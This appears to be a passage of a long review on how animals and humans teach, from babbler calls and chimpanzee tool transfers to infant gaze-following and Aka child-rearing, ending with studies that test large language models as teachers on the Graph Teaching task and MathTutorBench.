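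Pied babblers, group-living birds from southern Africa, teach their chicks what a call means. Adults make a purring sound while feeding nestlings. After the young leave the nest, the adults use the same call to lead them to food or away from danger. Nestlings normally start responding to the call at 13 days old. Nichola Raihani and Amanda Ridley played recordings of it during feeding visits on days 9 to 11, and the chicks responded by day 11. Playing the recordings between feeds had no such effect, so the chicks were learning to associate the sound with food. Calling also put the adults at a disadvantage, because those that purred more gained less weight.

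The superb fairywren, an Australian songbird, starts even earlier. Colombelli-Négrel, Hauber and colleagues (2012), in *Embryonic learning of vocal passwords in superb fairy-wrens reveals intruder cuckoo nestlings*, found that females call to their eggs. The chicks later use part of this call when begging for food. The researchers swapped eggs among 22 nests to check that the chicks had not inherited the call, and the chicks used their foster mother's call, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Mother Birds Teach Their Eggs a Secret Feed Me Password*. The call works as a password against cuckoos, which lay their eggs in fairywren nests. Wren embryos get about five days to learn it and cuckoo embryos only two, according to *Forging a New Link*.

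Biologists disagree about what these lessons cost the mother. *The cost of teaching embryos in superb fairy wrens* (Kleindorfer, Hoi and colleagues, 2014) found that predators raided nests more often when there was more calling. Critics objected that a raid is neither an immediate cost nor a cost to the mother herself. *Teaching behavior is responsive and costly in fairy-wrens* (2017) responds to them. But the fairywren may pass the test even if the critics are right, because Caro and Hauser also accept behaviour that brings the teacher no immediate benefit.

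### Chimpanzees and tamarins

In *Tool transfers are a form of teaching among chimpanzees*, Musgrave, Morgan and colleagues (2016) reviewed 224 hours of video from termite nests in the Goualougo Triangle, in the Republic of Congo. Chimpanzees there fish for termites with plant stems that they fray into a brush at one end. The videos showed 96 transfers of a stem from one chimpanzee to another, all started by the recipient. In the transfers the researchers analysed, the recipient was always a young chimpanzee and the donor was nearly always its mother. In the 30 seconds after a transfer, donors ate termites 2.7 fewer times on average than in the 30 seconds before, and recipients ate 2.8 more times. Some mothers limited this loss by bringing a spare stem or splitting theirs lengthwise.

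This is good evidence that donors lose food, but it doesn't show that recipients learn. They could catch more termites in the next half minute just because they have the stem. Musgrave and colleagues leave the effect of transfers on skill to longer studies. They also reject the idea that mothers are just giving in to pestering, because the mothers lost more by giving up the stem than they had from the pestering. However, the videos can't show how long the pestering would have gone on if a mother had refused.

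New observations from Senegal have the same weakness. Sánchez-Megías, Barciela and colleagues (2026), in *Savanna chimpanzee tool and fruit transfers facilitate the transmission of technological behaviours*, recorded 33 tool transfers. In 14 of them, a chimpanzee picked up a tool that another had just abandoned, and in 13 the owner let another chimpanzee take the tool. One transfer looks much more like a lesson. A mother called Soukki left her stick in an ant nest, went after her infant, who was wandering off, and brought her back to the nest. The infant pulled out the stick and ate the ants while Soukki watched. Sánchez-Megías and colleagues count tool transfers as teaching unless the owner had abandoned the tool, but their before-and-after comparisons use at most 11 transfers.

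The evidence on golden lion tamarins, small monkeys from Brazil, comes closer to testing whether juveniles learn. Adults sometimes call a juvenile over to a hole or a tangle of leaves where prey is hidden, then leave the juvenile to catch it. Observers have recorded 15 such cases. Troisi and colleagues gave five groups of wild tamarins a box of bananas and played recorded food-offering calls beside it for three of them. Six months later, with no calls playing, the juveniles that had heard the calls ate from the box about 42 times on average, compared with 21 for the others. But there were only seven juveniles, and the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Troisi and colleagues call the evidence suggestive and note that nobody has measured what the adults lose by calling.

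Reviewers differ on how much evidence they require to call a behavior teaching. Troisi and colleagues leave tamarins off their list of four. Musgrave and colleagues rate the evidence for tamarins and their relatives as inconclusive on both the cost and learning criteria, but judge that chimpanzees meet the criteria. Taylor accepts the case of a pallid bat that apparently helped a juvenile with a foraging task.

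### Why these species

Burdett and colleagues describe a theory, from Thornton and Raihani and from Fogarty and colleagues, that explains why this odd collection of species teaches. In this theory, teaching is a form of cooperation, so natural selection favours it only if the long-term benefits outweigh the disadvantages and the pupil has no easier way to learn.

We can write a rough version of this in the style of Hamilton's rule, the standard condition for the evolution of altruism between relatives. Teaching should spread if

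r × (B_taught − B_alone) > C.

Here r is how closely the pupil is related to the teacher, and C is what the teacher loses by teaching. B_taught is what the pupil gains with a teacher, and B_alone is what it would gain without one. Suppose a skill is worth 10 units of food to a young animal, and its mother (r = 0.5) loses 2 units by teaching it. If the youngster would never learn the skill alone, the lessons are worth 0.5 × 10 = 5 to her, which is more than she loses. If it would get 8 of the 10 units anyway by watching her, the lessons are worth only 0.5 × 2 = 1 to her, which is less than she loses.

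Being good at learning can prevent teaching from evolving. Young chimpanzees spend years beside their mothers and can learn a great deal by watching. A meerkat pup, by contrast, rarely finds a scorpion by itself, and its first mistake with one could kill it. Meerkats and babblers also raise their young in groups, which spreads the work of teaching among several adults. Ant nestmates are close relatives. Franks and Richardson concluded that the value of the information may have mattered more to the evolution of teaching than brain size. *Human Teaching and Cumulative Cultural Evolution* (Caldwell, Renner and Atkinson, 2017) reports that in Fogarty and colleagues' genetic models, selection likewise favoured teaching only in a narrow range of conditions.

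Comparisons within species give the theory some support. *Collective knowledge and the dynamics of culture in chimpanzees* reports that chimpanzees at Goualougo use a more complicated termite-fishing technique than those at Gombe in Tanzania, and that tools pass from experts to novices up to five to eight times as often at Goualougo. Female fairywrens call more to their eggs when researchers play cuckoo song near the nest, according to *Females that experience threat are better teachers*. People show a similar pattern. In a knot-tying experiment by Caldwell and colleagues, having an experienced partner helped people tie the most complex knots, but people tying simpler knots did just as well when they saw only the finished knot.

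The theory led biologists to expect teaching in animals that hunt alone, including birds of prey, but Howard and Hoppitt found none at osprey nests. Nobody has measured all the benefits and drawbacks for most species, so the theory is easy to fit to whatever researchers find. The list also partly reflects which animals researchers were able to study. The meerkats and babblers were used to people, so researchers could watch them up close and experiment on them.

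Still, teaching is scattered across species, which suggests that it evolved several times. If chimpanzees teach only a little, most of what is special about human teaching probably appeared after our ancestors split from theirs, about six or seven million years ago. That is recent compared with seeing or walking, so human teaching is not an especially old skill by Erdil's first test.

### What is different about human teaching

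Other animals that clearly teach each teach only one thing, or at most a few. When Thornton and Malapert trained meerkats to get food from an unfamiliar device, the trained animals did not help the young use it, and were more likely to block young meerkats than older ones from approaching it. Burdett and colleagues describe an experiment in which children, chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys were given a three-stage puzzle box. Only the children taught each other, and they did so rarely, with 23 instances among 35 children who each had 150 minutes with the box.

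Caldwell and colleagues attribute the narrowness of animal teaching to natural selection, which can shape a lesson only if the same lesson is useful for many generations. A person can teach a knot invented yesterday because she intends to change what someone else knows and can work out how. Caldwell and colleagues know of no evidence that any other animal teaches with this intention.

A babbler can attach a meaning to one call, but language also lets a person describe things that are absent or abstract and say which part of a demonstration matters. The psychologist Gergely Csibra argues that the ants pass on only the location of a particular food source, and that meerkats support their pups' learning without communicating anything. On his view, only humans communicate general knowledge. Meerkat pups do acquire a general skill, but they have to work it out through practice.

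People also adjust their teaching to what a particular learner believes. A meerkat responds to a pup's voice and an ant to taps, but neither would notice that a pupil had misunderstood. Kline uses the term "direct active teaching" for teaching in which information is chosen for how the learner will interpret it, and she found no clear case of it outside our species. Mindreading alone doesn't seem to be enough. Musgrave and colleagues cite experiments in which captive chimpanzees could tell what others knew, yet chimpanzees teach little, if at all.

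### From ants to machines

The ant leader's rule would fit in a few lines of code: head for the food, stop when the tapping stops, and go on when it starts again. In the babbler experiment, a loudspeaker did part of the teaching. So evolution can produce a kind of teaching that is easy to reproduce in a machine.

But natural selection had already done the difficult part, finding a lesson that works, by selecting among variations over a great many generations while the subject hardly changed. An AI system explaining a new theorem has to invent the lesson, and the next theorem will need a different one. We can infer very little from the ants' success about how hard it is to invent lessons.

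Only one species teaches in an open-ended way. If the cost-benefit theory is right that teaching is rare because it seldom gives animals a net advantage, this is weak evidence that open-ended teaching is extremely hard to build. Wheels, for example, are easy to make even though no animal has them. A developer can train an AI system to teach whether or not teaching would have helped an animal in the wild.

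LLMs already use language and will try to teach almost any subject. We can't learn from other animals how hard it is for a machine to adjust its teaching to what a particular learner believes, because no other animal clearly does this.

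## How people come to teach and to be taught

At about the age of five, children begin to adjust their teaching to what a particular learner believes. Psychologists disagree about how much of this ability children inherit and how much they learn from the people around them. This disagreement matters because the argument about oversight starts from the claim that human teaching rests on evolved capacities. Some of those capacities may belong to the pupil, and the best-known theory on the subject is mostly about pupils.

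### Infants as pupils

A baby who watches her father press a lever on an unfamiliar box can't tell whether the lever does anything, whether other boxes work the same way, or whether he just enjoys pressing levers. The psychologists Gergely Csibra and György Gergely think infants have evolved a way to deal with this problem. In their theory, natural pedagogy, infants are ready from birth to learn general facts from adults who signal that they are communicating. If the father catches the baby's eye and says "look!" in a sing-song voice before pressing the lever, she expects him to be showing her something that also holds for other boxes of the same kind.

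Psychologists call such signals ostensive cues. Forgács (2024), in *Meaning as mentalization*, lists three that infants may recognise by four or five months: eye contact, infant-directed speech, and turn-taking, in which the adult responds to what the infant does. Infants can detect all three by looking and listening, so the theory doesn't require them to know what the adult is thinking. Csibra, in *Recognizing Communicative Intentions in Infancy*, argues that infants can recognise that someone means to communicate before they have any idea what the message is.

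Senju and Csibra (2008), in *Gaze following in human infants depends on communicative signals*, tested part of the theory on 40 six-month-olds, with ten in each of four conditions. Each infant watched six short videos of a woman sitting at a table with a toy on either side of her. The woman began by looking down and ended by turning her head towards one of the toys, while an eye tracker recorded where the infant looked. Senju and Csibra scored each infant as

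(c − i) / (c + i),

where c is the number of videos in which the infant looked first at the woman's toy and i is the number in which the infant looked first at the other one. An infant who followed her gaze four times out of six would score (4 − 2)/6, or about 0.33. An infant who looked at random would score about zero.

The conditions differed only in the two seconds before the woman turned. In one, she looked into the camera and raised her eyebrows, and the infants then tended to follow her gaze. In another, she kept looking down while a moving cartoon covered her head. These infants did not tend to follow her gaze, although they had looked at the cartoon for about as long as the others had looked at her face. The other two conditions kept the cartoon and added a voice saying "Hello". The infants followed the woman's gaze when the voice was infant-directed, but not when the same speaker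 said the word flatly, as if to an adult.

Western parents spend a lot of time face to face with their babies, so these infants might have learned to respond to such cues. Hernik and Broesch (2019), in *Infant gaze following depends on communicative signals*, repeated the voice test on Tanna, an island in Vanuatu where parents and infants spend less time face to face. They took a portable eye tracker to families' homes and showed 22 infants videos of local women, with a greeting in the local language. Again, the infants followed the woman's gaze only after infant-directed speech. So the response doesn't seem to depend on Western parenting, but it might still depend on experience, since adults on Tanna also use infant-directed speech. Hernik and Broesch did not test eye contact, which infants on Tanna probably experience less often than Western infants do.

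### The woman who shivered

The cues might work because they are communicative, or just because they make the woman more interesting. In *Is ostension any more than attention?*, Szufnarowska, Rohlfing and colleagues (2014) tried to separate these explanations by showing 22 six-month-olds five versions of the video. The infants followed the woman's gaze after she looked into the camera, but also after she shivered with her eyes down, which is not a communicative signal. They did not follow it when she had simply kept looking down. Nodding gave borderline results, with or without eye contact. The researchers concluded that "one of the central pillars of natural pedagogy is false".

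In *For the record*, Csibra, Hernik and colleagues replied that the analysis had used a lenient statistical test and had more than doubled the size of the effects. They pointed out that, with the usual test, the infants reliably followed the woman's gaze after eye contact but not after shivering. This is only narrowly correct, since doubling the published p-values, as the stricter test requires, gives about 0.044 for eye contact and 0.054 for shivering, on either side of the conventional limit of 0.05. Results this close together are no evidence that eye contact works better.

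Csibra and colleagues raised better objections to the design. Every infant saw all five versions, so a friendly look in one video could have affected how the infant reacted to the next. The infants also spent less time looking at the woman's face when she gave no cue, so they may have missed her starting to turn. And "attention" explains little unless researchers can measure it separately from gaze following, which it is supposed to cause.

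Members of the same team addressed the first of these objections with a larger experiment on 94 six-month-olds, with different infants in each condition. Ishikawa, Senju and Itakura (2020) reported in *Learning Process of Gaze Following* that gaze following did not differ between eye contact, shivering and no cue at all. This contradicts the strict version of natural pedagogy, in which young infants follow gaze only when someone addresses them. It also counts against the rival explanation, because the infants didn't seem to need an attention-grabbing cue either.

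The biggest study doesn't settle whether eye contact makes infants more likely to follow gaze, because it used only the videos with eye contact, in order to compare groups of infants rather than cues. *The development of gaze following in monolingual and bilingual infants* (Byers-Heinlein, Tsui and colleagues, 2020) combined results from 93 infants aged six to nine months and 229 aged 12 to 15 months, in 11 laboratories across eight countries. Infants growing up with one language and with two followed gaze about equally well, and the older infants did it better than the younger ones.

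Ishikawa and colleagues suggest a way to reconcile the results. They describe an experiment in which eye contact raised the heart rate of ten-month-olds, and infants with higher heart rates were more likely to follow the model's gaze, whether or not there had been eye contact. Perhaps the cues work by arousing the infant, and other things can do that too. Ishikawa and colleagues then simulated an infant who learns to follow gaze by ordinary trial and error. In a simple version of their model, the value Q that the infant places on following gaze changes after each trial by the rule

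new Q = Q + α × (R × P × C − Q).

Here R is the reward for looking at the same thing as the adult, P is how often following gaze brings that reward, C is the strength of the communicative cue, and α is the speed of learning. Ishikawa and colleagues set R and P to 1 and α to 0.005, and let C vary between 0.5 and 1.5. If Q starts at zero, one trial raises it to 0.0075 with the strongest cue and to 0.0025 with the weakest. In the version they think most realistic, a strong cue also arouses the infant and speeds up learning. After about 1,750 trials, learning levels off and the simulated infant follows gaze roughly three times out of four, with or without a cue.

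On this account, infants with less practice need the cues more, which might explain why laboratories get different results. Gaze following would also be largely a learned habit. But Ishikawa and colleagues built their simulated infant to find it rewarding from the start to look at what an adult was looking at. A real infant would need another source for this preference, and inheritance is the obvious candidate.

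Following someone's gaze is only a first step in learning from them. Çetinçelik, Rowland and Snijders (2021), in *Do the Eyes Have It?*, reviewed 77 articles and found considerable evidence that infants learn more about objects, and connect words to them more readily, when an adult's gaze guides them. They think gaze probably helps more than simple attention-getters, but too few experiments compare the two directly to be sure. They also suggest that infants may come to treat gaze as communicative only gradually, over their first two years.

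Trusting a teacher can also discourage exploration. Hewlett and Roulette describe an experiment by Bonawitz and colleagues in which children played with a toy that could do several things. Children who had seen a teacher demonstrate one of these concentrated on it and hardly looked for the others, while children who had seen no demonstration explored more and found more. Concentrating on what the teacher shows is sensible if the teacher is helpful, but it could be a harmful habit in someone overseeing an AI system, who needs to look for what the system has left out.

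Whatever abilities infants inherit for learning from others also work when the teacher is a machine. In all the gaze-following experiments, the teacher was a video, and a recorded "Hello" in the right voice was enough to affect where infants looked. A machine can easily produce cues like these, but adults learning a new theorem need much more from their teacher.

### Children as teachers

Children start correcting other people before they can explain anything. Brandl and colleagues review experiments in which toddlers of 18 and 24 months watched an adult who was about to look for an object in the wrong place. The toddlers pointed to the right place without waiting for the adult to make the mistake.

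Three-year-olds teach a game by demonstrating it, stepping in physically and giving short commands. They are poor judges of whether the lesson worked. When asked how they know that a friend has learned the game, they tend to say something like "because I taught him". Four- and five-year-olds are more likely to say that the friend played well, and they can work out from a mistake what the friend hasn't understood. By five or six, children explain more, combine words with gestures better and adapt their help to the learner's ability. They also begin to realise that a teacher acts on beliefs about what the learner knows, and that those beliefs may be wrong.

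These changes accompany children's growing understanding that people can hold false beliefs. In the standard test, a child watches someone put a toy in a box and leave the room. Somebody else moves the toy, and the child has to say where the first person will look. Most three-year-olds say the new location, while most five-year-olds correctly say the old one. Children who do better on such tests also tend to teach better, which makes sense if good teaching requires knowing that the pupil may be mistaken.

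Toddlers may understand some of this earlier, but the evidence for that has weakened. *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)* reports a failure to replicate a well-known experiment that seemed to show that very young children expect people to act on false beliefs. In the new attempt, the children did not anticipate what the actor would do even when beliefs were irrelevant, so the result doesn't show that they can't understand false beliefs either. A toddler who points to a lost object may understand that the adult is mistaken, or may just know where the object is and want to help.

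Children who understand what someone knows don't always use that understanding to decide whom to teach. In experiments that Brandl and colleagues cite, American children aged three to six could say which of two puppets already knew a game, but they were no more likely to teach the one that didn't. In another experiment, they preferred to pass information to the better-informed person, even after that person had said they already knew it.

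### Instinct or gadget

Sidney Strauss and Margalit Ziv, who study how children teach, argue that teaching is a natural ability, as many linguists believe language is. According to Brandl and colleagues, they list seven signs of this. Teaching has a complex structure suited to a particular survival problem, it is distinct from general intelligence, people do it without being aware of its underlying logic, and no other animal does it. It also exists in every society, develops in the same order everywhere and needs no formal instruction.

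Brandl and colleagues object that reading and writing would meet the first four conditions, although people invented literacy only a few thousand years ago. They agree that every society teaches and that children can learn to teach without lessons in it. But they think children still learn it from other people, by watching them, copying them and being their pupils. They call the result a cognitive gadget, a mental skill that each child puts together from older parts.

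Teaching combines several abilities, including spotting errors, tracking a pupil's progress, resisting the urge to take over and inferring what others are thinking. None of these evolved for teaching, just as wheels and wires were not invented for bicycles. On this view, children inherit a "genetic starter kit" that helps with every kind of social learning. Compared with other animals, they are more tolerant of others, more interested in them, and better at association and self-control. Brandl and colleagues predict that a child with this kit who never encountered teaching would not teach at all, or would teach only as simply as other animals do.

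They offer four lines of evidence, beginning with the importance of general abilities. In one experiment, Davis-Unger and Carlson tested American children aged three and a half to five and a half on mindreading and on executive function, which includes self-control, attention and working memory. The children then taught an adult a board game. Both scores predicted how well the children taught, but executive function was the better predictor. In another experiment, British adults had their brains scanned while they taught someone which key to press for each colour. A region that normally responds to surprises in a person's own learning also responded to surprises in the pupil's.

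This shows which abilities teachers use, but not where the tendency to teach comes from. We talk with lungs and tongues that evolved for breathing and eating, but we may still inherit something specifically for speech. Similarly, Strauss and Ziv don't claim that mindreading evolved for teaching. People could inherit a small urge to help others learn and act on it using the general abilities that Brandl and colleagues describe.

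They also argue that adults teach very differently in different cultures. When teaching a child a game, American caregivers took the lead, guiding and praising, while caregivers in Vanuatu shared the task with the child. Among the Tsimane, who forage and farm in lowland Bolivia, children under four hear less than a minute of speech addressed to them per daylight hour. Schooling also seems to change how parents teach. Quechua caregivers in Peru and Maya caregivers in Guatemala with more schooling used more verbal instruction with their own children.

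Brandl and colleagues concede that such variation alone might only mean that an instinct for teaching develops differently in different places. Languages also vary enormously, and that hasn't settled whether people inherit a capacity for language. The effect of schooling is harder to explain this way, although parents with more schooling may also differ in other ways.

How children teach also varies. In Vanuatu, children taught mainly by taking part together and giving short commands until they were eight, and explanations became common only at nine, about four years later than in industrialised countries. Maya children aged three to five also gave mostly commands, and explained more at six or seven, and more again after eight. But in all these places commands come before explanations. We would expect this if children inherit the sequence and experience affects its timing, but also if explaining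 is harder.

A different result from Vanuatu is harder to reconcile with Strauss and Ziv's view. At every age from four to 11, most children there took having taught someone as evidence that the person had learned. Children in industrialised countries shift towards checking the learner's performance by age five, but these children did not. Brandl and colleagues connect this to a local view of knowledge as something people absorb from legitimate authorities. If they are right, the habit of checking whether a pupil has understood, which a learner model depends on, is at least partly cultural.

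The last line of evidence that teaching is a cultural invention is that its methods improve over generations. Brandl and colleagues describe initiations on the island of Malakula, where men dressed as ghosts frightened the boys, then showed them how the trick worked so that they could perform it for the next generation. Craft workshops, monasteries and teacher training colleges have accumulated more elaborate methods. But people can improve on inherited abilities as well as invented ones. Athletics coaching has advanced a great deal in a century, even though running is not a cultural invention.

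As Brandl and colleagues argue, the four lines of evidence are more convincing together than apart. Together they make it likely that culture shapes much of what a mature teacher does, but they don't rule out an inherited inclination to teach. Brandl and colleagues themselves call for more definitive evidence and for theories between the two extremes. The obvious experiment, raising children who never encounter teaching to see whether they teach, would be unethical.

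### Ten infants in the Congo Basin

The instinct view would be difficult to defend if some societies hardly taught at all. The anthropologist David Lancy has claimed something close to this. In a 2010 review that Hewlett and Roulette quote, he concluded that teaching is rare in the accounts of anthropologists and historians, and that it has "largely been superfluous" to the transmission of culture. In his account, children in small communities learn by watching, joining in and practising.

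Hewlett and Roulette looked for teaching among the Aka, who live by hunting and gathering in the forests of central Africa. They filmed ten infants aged 12 to 14 months for about an hour each, usually in or near camp. They counted an act as teaching if someone changed their behaviour to help the infant learn a skill or a piece of knowledge. In 10.1 hours of video they found 169 such acts, which they grouped into 112 episodes:

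| Type of teaching | Example | Acts |
|---|---|---|
| Natural pedagogy | Pointing to draw attention to how to cut with a knife | 41 |
| Demonstration | Showing how to search for yams with a digging stick | 30 |
| Negative feedback | Making irritated noises when the infant hits someone | 27 |
| Moving the infant's body | Moving the infant's body to teach a dance | 17 |
| Setting a task | Getting the infant to take a bowl to someone | 14 |
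| Redirecting | Moving the infant away from a fire | 13 |
| Positive feedback | Smiling when the infant dances well | 12 |
| Providing an opportunity | Handing over a machete and watching | 9 |
| Verbal explanation | Explaining how to build a fire | 6 |

This comes to about 11 teaching episodes an hour, far more than Hewlett had expected after decades of work with the Aka. Mothers carried out about three-fifths of the acts. Episodes lasted 20 seconds on average, but nearly half took less than three seconds. In one, a parent watched an infant cutting food rapidly with a knife, then silently reached over and adjusted the infant's arm. An anthropologist recording everything that happens in a camp could easily miss an act like that.

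Lancy means something partly different by teaching than Hewlett and Roulette do. Lancy was writing about instruction by dedicated adults, as in schools, and the videos contain almost none of it. They show many small adjustments, mostly without words. The Aka value personal autonomy highly, even in infants, and their word *mateya* means guidance that a child is free to ignore. The infants also spent about nine minutes an hour practising skills in play, compared with about four in teaching episodes, so Lancy is right that much of their learning happened without a teacher.

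The study partly supports the theory of natural pedagogy. Aka adults drew infants' attention to skills before showing them, and infants imitated the skill immediately about 41% of the time. But Hewlett and Roulette heard no infant-directed speech, one of the theory's main cues. The adults relied more on pointing and touch.

Ten infants is a small sample, and a civil war in the Central African Republic prevented Hewlett and Roulette from filming more. They filmed mostly in the morning and late afternoon, when adults had time to spare. They also didn't measure what the infants eventually learned, so the acts meet their definition of teaching but not the full functional one. Other research they cite suggests that teaching falls to two or three episodes a day as Aka children get older. Still, a society without schools or even a word for teaching taught its infants constantly. This fits an inherited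 inclination to teach, but it also fits the gadget view, because the infants were getting plenty of examples to copy.

### Experts who misjudge beginners

Adults make a milder version of the three-year-old's mistake. In 1990 the psychologist Elizabeth Newton had people tap out the rhythms of well-known songs for listeners to identify. The tappers expected listeners to identify about half of the songs, but the listeners got three out of 120. The tappers heard the tune in their heads as they tapped, and apparently couldn't imagine what the taps sounded like without it.

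Knowing more about a subject can make it harder to judge what beginners will find difficult. Pamela Hinds reported in 1999 that people with more expertise at a task were worse at predicting how long beginners would take. They tended to underestimate the time, and techniques meant to correct this did little good. People with intermediate skill may be better judges, perhaps because they remember what was difficult. Mitchell Nathan and Anthony Petrosino found in 2003 that trainee teachers who had studied more mathematics were more likely to think that students should master equations before tackling word problems, although students often find the word problems easier.

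These experiments measured misjudgement, not learning, and an expert who asks enough questions can still teach well. But some teachers are less likely to ask. Brandl and colleagues cite research suggesting that teachers in China often expect students to notice when they are lost and ask for help, whereas American teachers are supposed to watch for confusion and try other explanations. If an expert wrongly assumes that students are following, and the students don't realise that they aren't, the problem could go unnoticed for a whole term.

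Like human experts, LLMs are poor at imagining a struggling student. Human experts were at least once beginners in the same subject, though that experience seems to help less than one would hope. It may be better for an AI system to explain a discovery to people who are nearly experts, who can then explain it to everyone else.

### What a machine could copy

If Strauss and Ziv are right, the first premise of the argument about oversight is true, and a machine would have to teach without an ability that people inherit. That need not be hard, since ants teach without it too.

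If Brandl and colleagues are right, children learn to teach from other people's example, and a machine might learn to teach from the textbooks and worked solutions in its training data. But a child who learns to teach already has the starter kit, and people rarely write down what they can assume every reader already has. A teacher may read in a manual that it's best to wait before giving the answer, but reading this doesn't give them the self-control to wait or the habit of noticing that the pupil has gone quiet.

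A machine may not need everything that human teaching relies on. Tolerance of others matters a great deal to an animal that has to let a clumsy youngster handle its food, but a chatbot loses nothing by answering the same question 50 times. The Aka parent who silently adjusts an infant's arm leaves no text for an LLM to learn from, but overseers seldom need that kind of lesson. They need explanations of abstract ideas, which people do write down.

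Children also learn to teach by trying it. Brandl and colleagues give the example of a child who tries to get a younger sibling to crack nuts, until someone points out that the sibling is too small to hold the hammer. Written lessons contain very few corrections like that, so a machine would have to get them by teaching real people.

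## Laboratory tests and benchmarks of AI teachers

Researchers have tested LLMs as teachers on small artificial tasks, where a computer can work out the best possible lesson, and on benchmarks, which mostly cover school mathematics. In one artificial task, most LLMs chose lessons almost as well as an ideal teacher. On the benchmarks, LLMs usually know the material but give too much help, solving the problem or explaining it when a good tutor would ask a question.

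### Choosing what to reveal

In the Graph Teaching task, a learner moves down a network of numbered circles and collects the points in each circle she reaches. She always takes the highest-scoring route she can make from the connections she knows. The teacher sees all the connections but not which ones the learner knows. After watching her make one journey, the teacher tells her about one connection, aiming to make her next journey earn as many points as possible.

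The instructions in *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?* include an example with ten circles and 17 connections. The learner starts at circle 0. Circle 1 is worth 2 points, circle 7 is worth 3, circles 2, 5 and 8 are worth 1 each, and the others are worth nothing. She goes 0 → 1 → 5 → 8 and earns 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 points. If the teacher reveals the connection from 5 to 7, she can earn 2 + 1 + 3 = 6 next time. Revealing the connection from 5 to 9 would not raise her score.

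The teacher can be certain that the learner didn't know the connection from 5 to 7, because otherwise she would have used it. Teaching the connection from 4 to 7 is riskier because it helps only if she already knows how to get from 1 to 4, in which case she would earn 2 + 0 + 3 = 5.

An ideal teacher, which the study calls the Bayes-optimal teacher, weighs up every set of connections that the learner might know. The usefulness of revealing connection x after seeing journey j is

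U(x) = sum over K of P(K | j) × [V(K + x) − V(K)].

K is a set of connections, P(K | j) is the probability that the learner knows exactly that set, given her journey, and V(K) is the most she can earn with it. With 17 connections there are 2^17, or 131,072, possible sets. Revealing the connection from 5 to 7 gains her 2 points under every set that fits her journey, so its usefulness U is 2. Revealing the connection from 4 to 7 gains her 1 point if she knows the way from 1 to 4 and 0 otherwise. If she was equally likely to know or not know each connection beforehand, its U is about a third. The teacher's score is the usefulness of the chosen connection divided by that of the best one, so revealing 5 to 7 scores 1 and revealing 4 to 7 scores about 0.17.

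A teacher could ignore the learner and pick the connection whose two circles hold the most points. In this example that is also the connection from 5 to 7, so the teacher would choose correctly. But if circles 1 and 5 were worth 3 points each and circle 7 only 2, the teacher would pick the connection from 1 to 5, which the learner has just used, and she would learn nothing.

The study compared teachers' choices with this points rule, with a rule that favors connections lower in the network, and with a mixture of the two. It also tested weaker versions of the ideal teacher, one that ignores the learner's journey and another that doesn't assume she took her best route. Two more methods leave out the learner and value each connection by the routes that run through it.

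### How people and models chose

In *Mentalizing and heuristics as distinct cognitive strategies in human teaching*, Harootonian, Griffiths and colleagues (2025) had already given the task to people, who fell into two groups. One group scored highly and seemed to reason about what the learner didn't know, while the other scored lower and seemed to rely on rules of thumb, which take less effort.

Most of the same researchers then gave the task to 12 LLMs, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025. Each model worked through 20 networks and their mirror images, usually 30 to 40 times, with no feedback on its advice. Most models scored close to the ideal teacher, and the ideal teacher's formula predicted most models' choices better than any rival rule. Seven models also had difficulty with much the same networks as people did, with correlations between 0.76 and 0.89. GPT-4o was closest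 to people in the average and spread of its scores.

Another experiment tested whether making teachers think about what the learner doesn't know improves their teaching. Before choosing a connection to reveal during practice, some teachers had to mark three that the learner probably didn't know. Others had to mark three connections to high-value circles, and the rest marked nothing. All the teachers then taught five test networks without marking any connections. The points rule gives bad advice on these networks.

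People who had practised marking gaps taught better, and the benefit lasted into the test. The models marked sensible gaps when asked, but this didn't reliably improve their teaching. Several taught worse after practising marking, most clearly after marking the high-value circles. The models may not have benefited because they were already near the top of the scale. The researchers also suggest that people take shortcuts to save effort, so a prompt that makes them do the harder thinking helps, while a model may not face the same trade-off. Neither explanation shows why several models got worse.

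### What a perfectly rational learner leaves out

A model can match the ideal teacher's choices without reasoning about the learner. The researchers note that it could have learned a complicated shortcut that maps journeys and points to good advice. They propose testing this with networks designed so that shortcuts fail, and with learners who don't always take their best route.

The learner is also unrealistically easy to teach. It is a program that never forgets or misunderstands and immediately makes the best use of what it is told, and the teacher knows in advance that it chooses the best route it can. Real teachers have to find out how a learner thinks, and the theory of machine teaching suggests that this is much of what makes teaching difficult. Unlike people in Bayesian models of pedagogy, the program also doesn't reason about why the teacher chose a particular connection.

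The lesson is a single fact of a kind the learner already understands, so the teacher doesn't have to explain anything. The teacher acts once and gets no reply, so the task can't show whether an LLM would notice that a learner had misunderstood. Still, the models chose lessons to suit a particular learner's gaps, which counts against the view that machines can't adjust their teaching to a learner at all.

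### Solving problems and teaching them

*MathTutorBench* (Macina, Daheim and colleagues, 2025) tests LLMs on seven tasks from mathematics tutoring. In two tasks on the mathematics, the model must solve a problem and break a solution into guiding questions. In three on the student's work, it must judge whether a solution is right, find the first mistake, and reach the correct answer even though the student has proposed a wrong one. In the last two, it writes the tutor's next reply, given either a plain instruction to be useful and caring or a longer one that recommends nudges and guiding questions.

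To grade the replies, Macina and colleagues trained a small model on pairs of better and worse tutoring replies. In a separate test, it preferred an expert teacher's reply to a novice's 84% of the time. An LLM's score for teaching is the share of its replies that this grader preferred to a human teacher's. These are the results for six of the eight LLMs, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Model | Solves the problem | Finds the first mistake | Teaching, plain instruction | Teaching, longer instruction |
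|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| LearnLM 1.5 Pro | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| SocraticLM | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 0.88 | 0.47 | 0.06 | 0.07 |

Macina and colleagues describe a trade-off between subject expertise and teaching. The clearest case is Qwen2.5-Math, a model specialized for mathematical reasoning, which solves 88% of the problems but almost never writes the better tutoring reply. Across all eight models, however, scores for solving and for teaching with the plain instruction are almost uncorrelated. LearnLM, which Google trained for teaching and has tried in classrooms, ranks first at solving and joint first at teaching with the plain instruction, so a model can be good at both.

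Models can also get worse at solving math problems when they talk to a confused student. Llama 3.1 70B solved 91% of problems by itself, but only 19% when the conversation contained a student's wrong answer. GPT-4o still solved 84% with the wrong answer present.

These models date from 2024 or earlier. The grader gives higher scores to a particular style of teaching, so a reply full of hints would score well even if a real student learned nothing from it.

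### Students that are also language models

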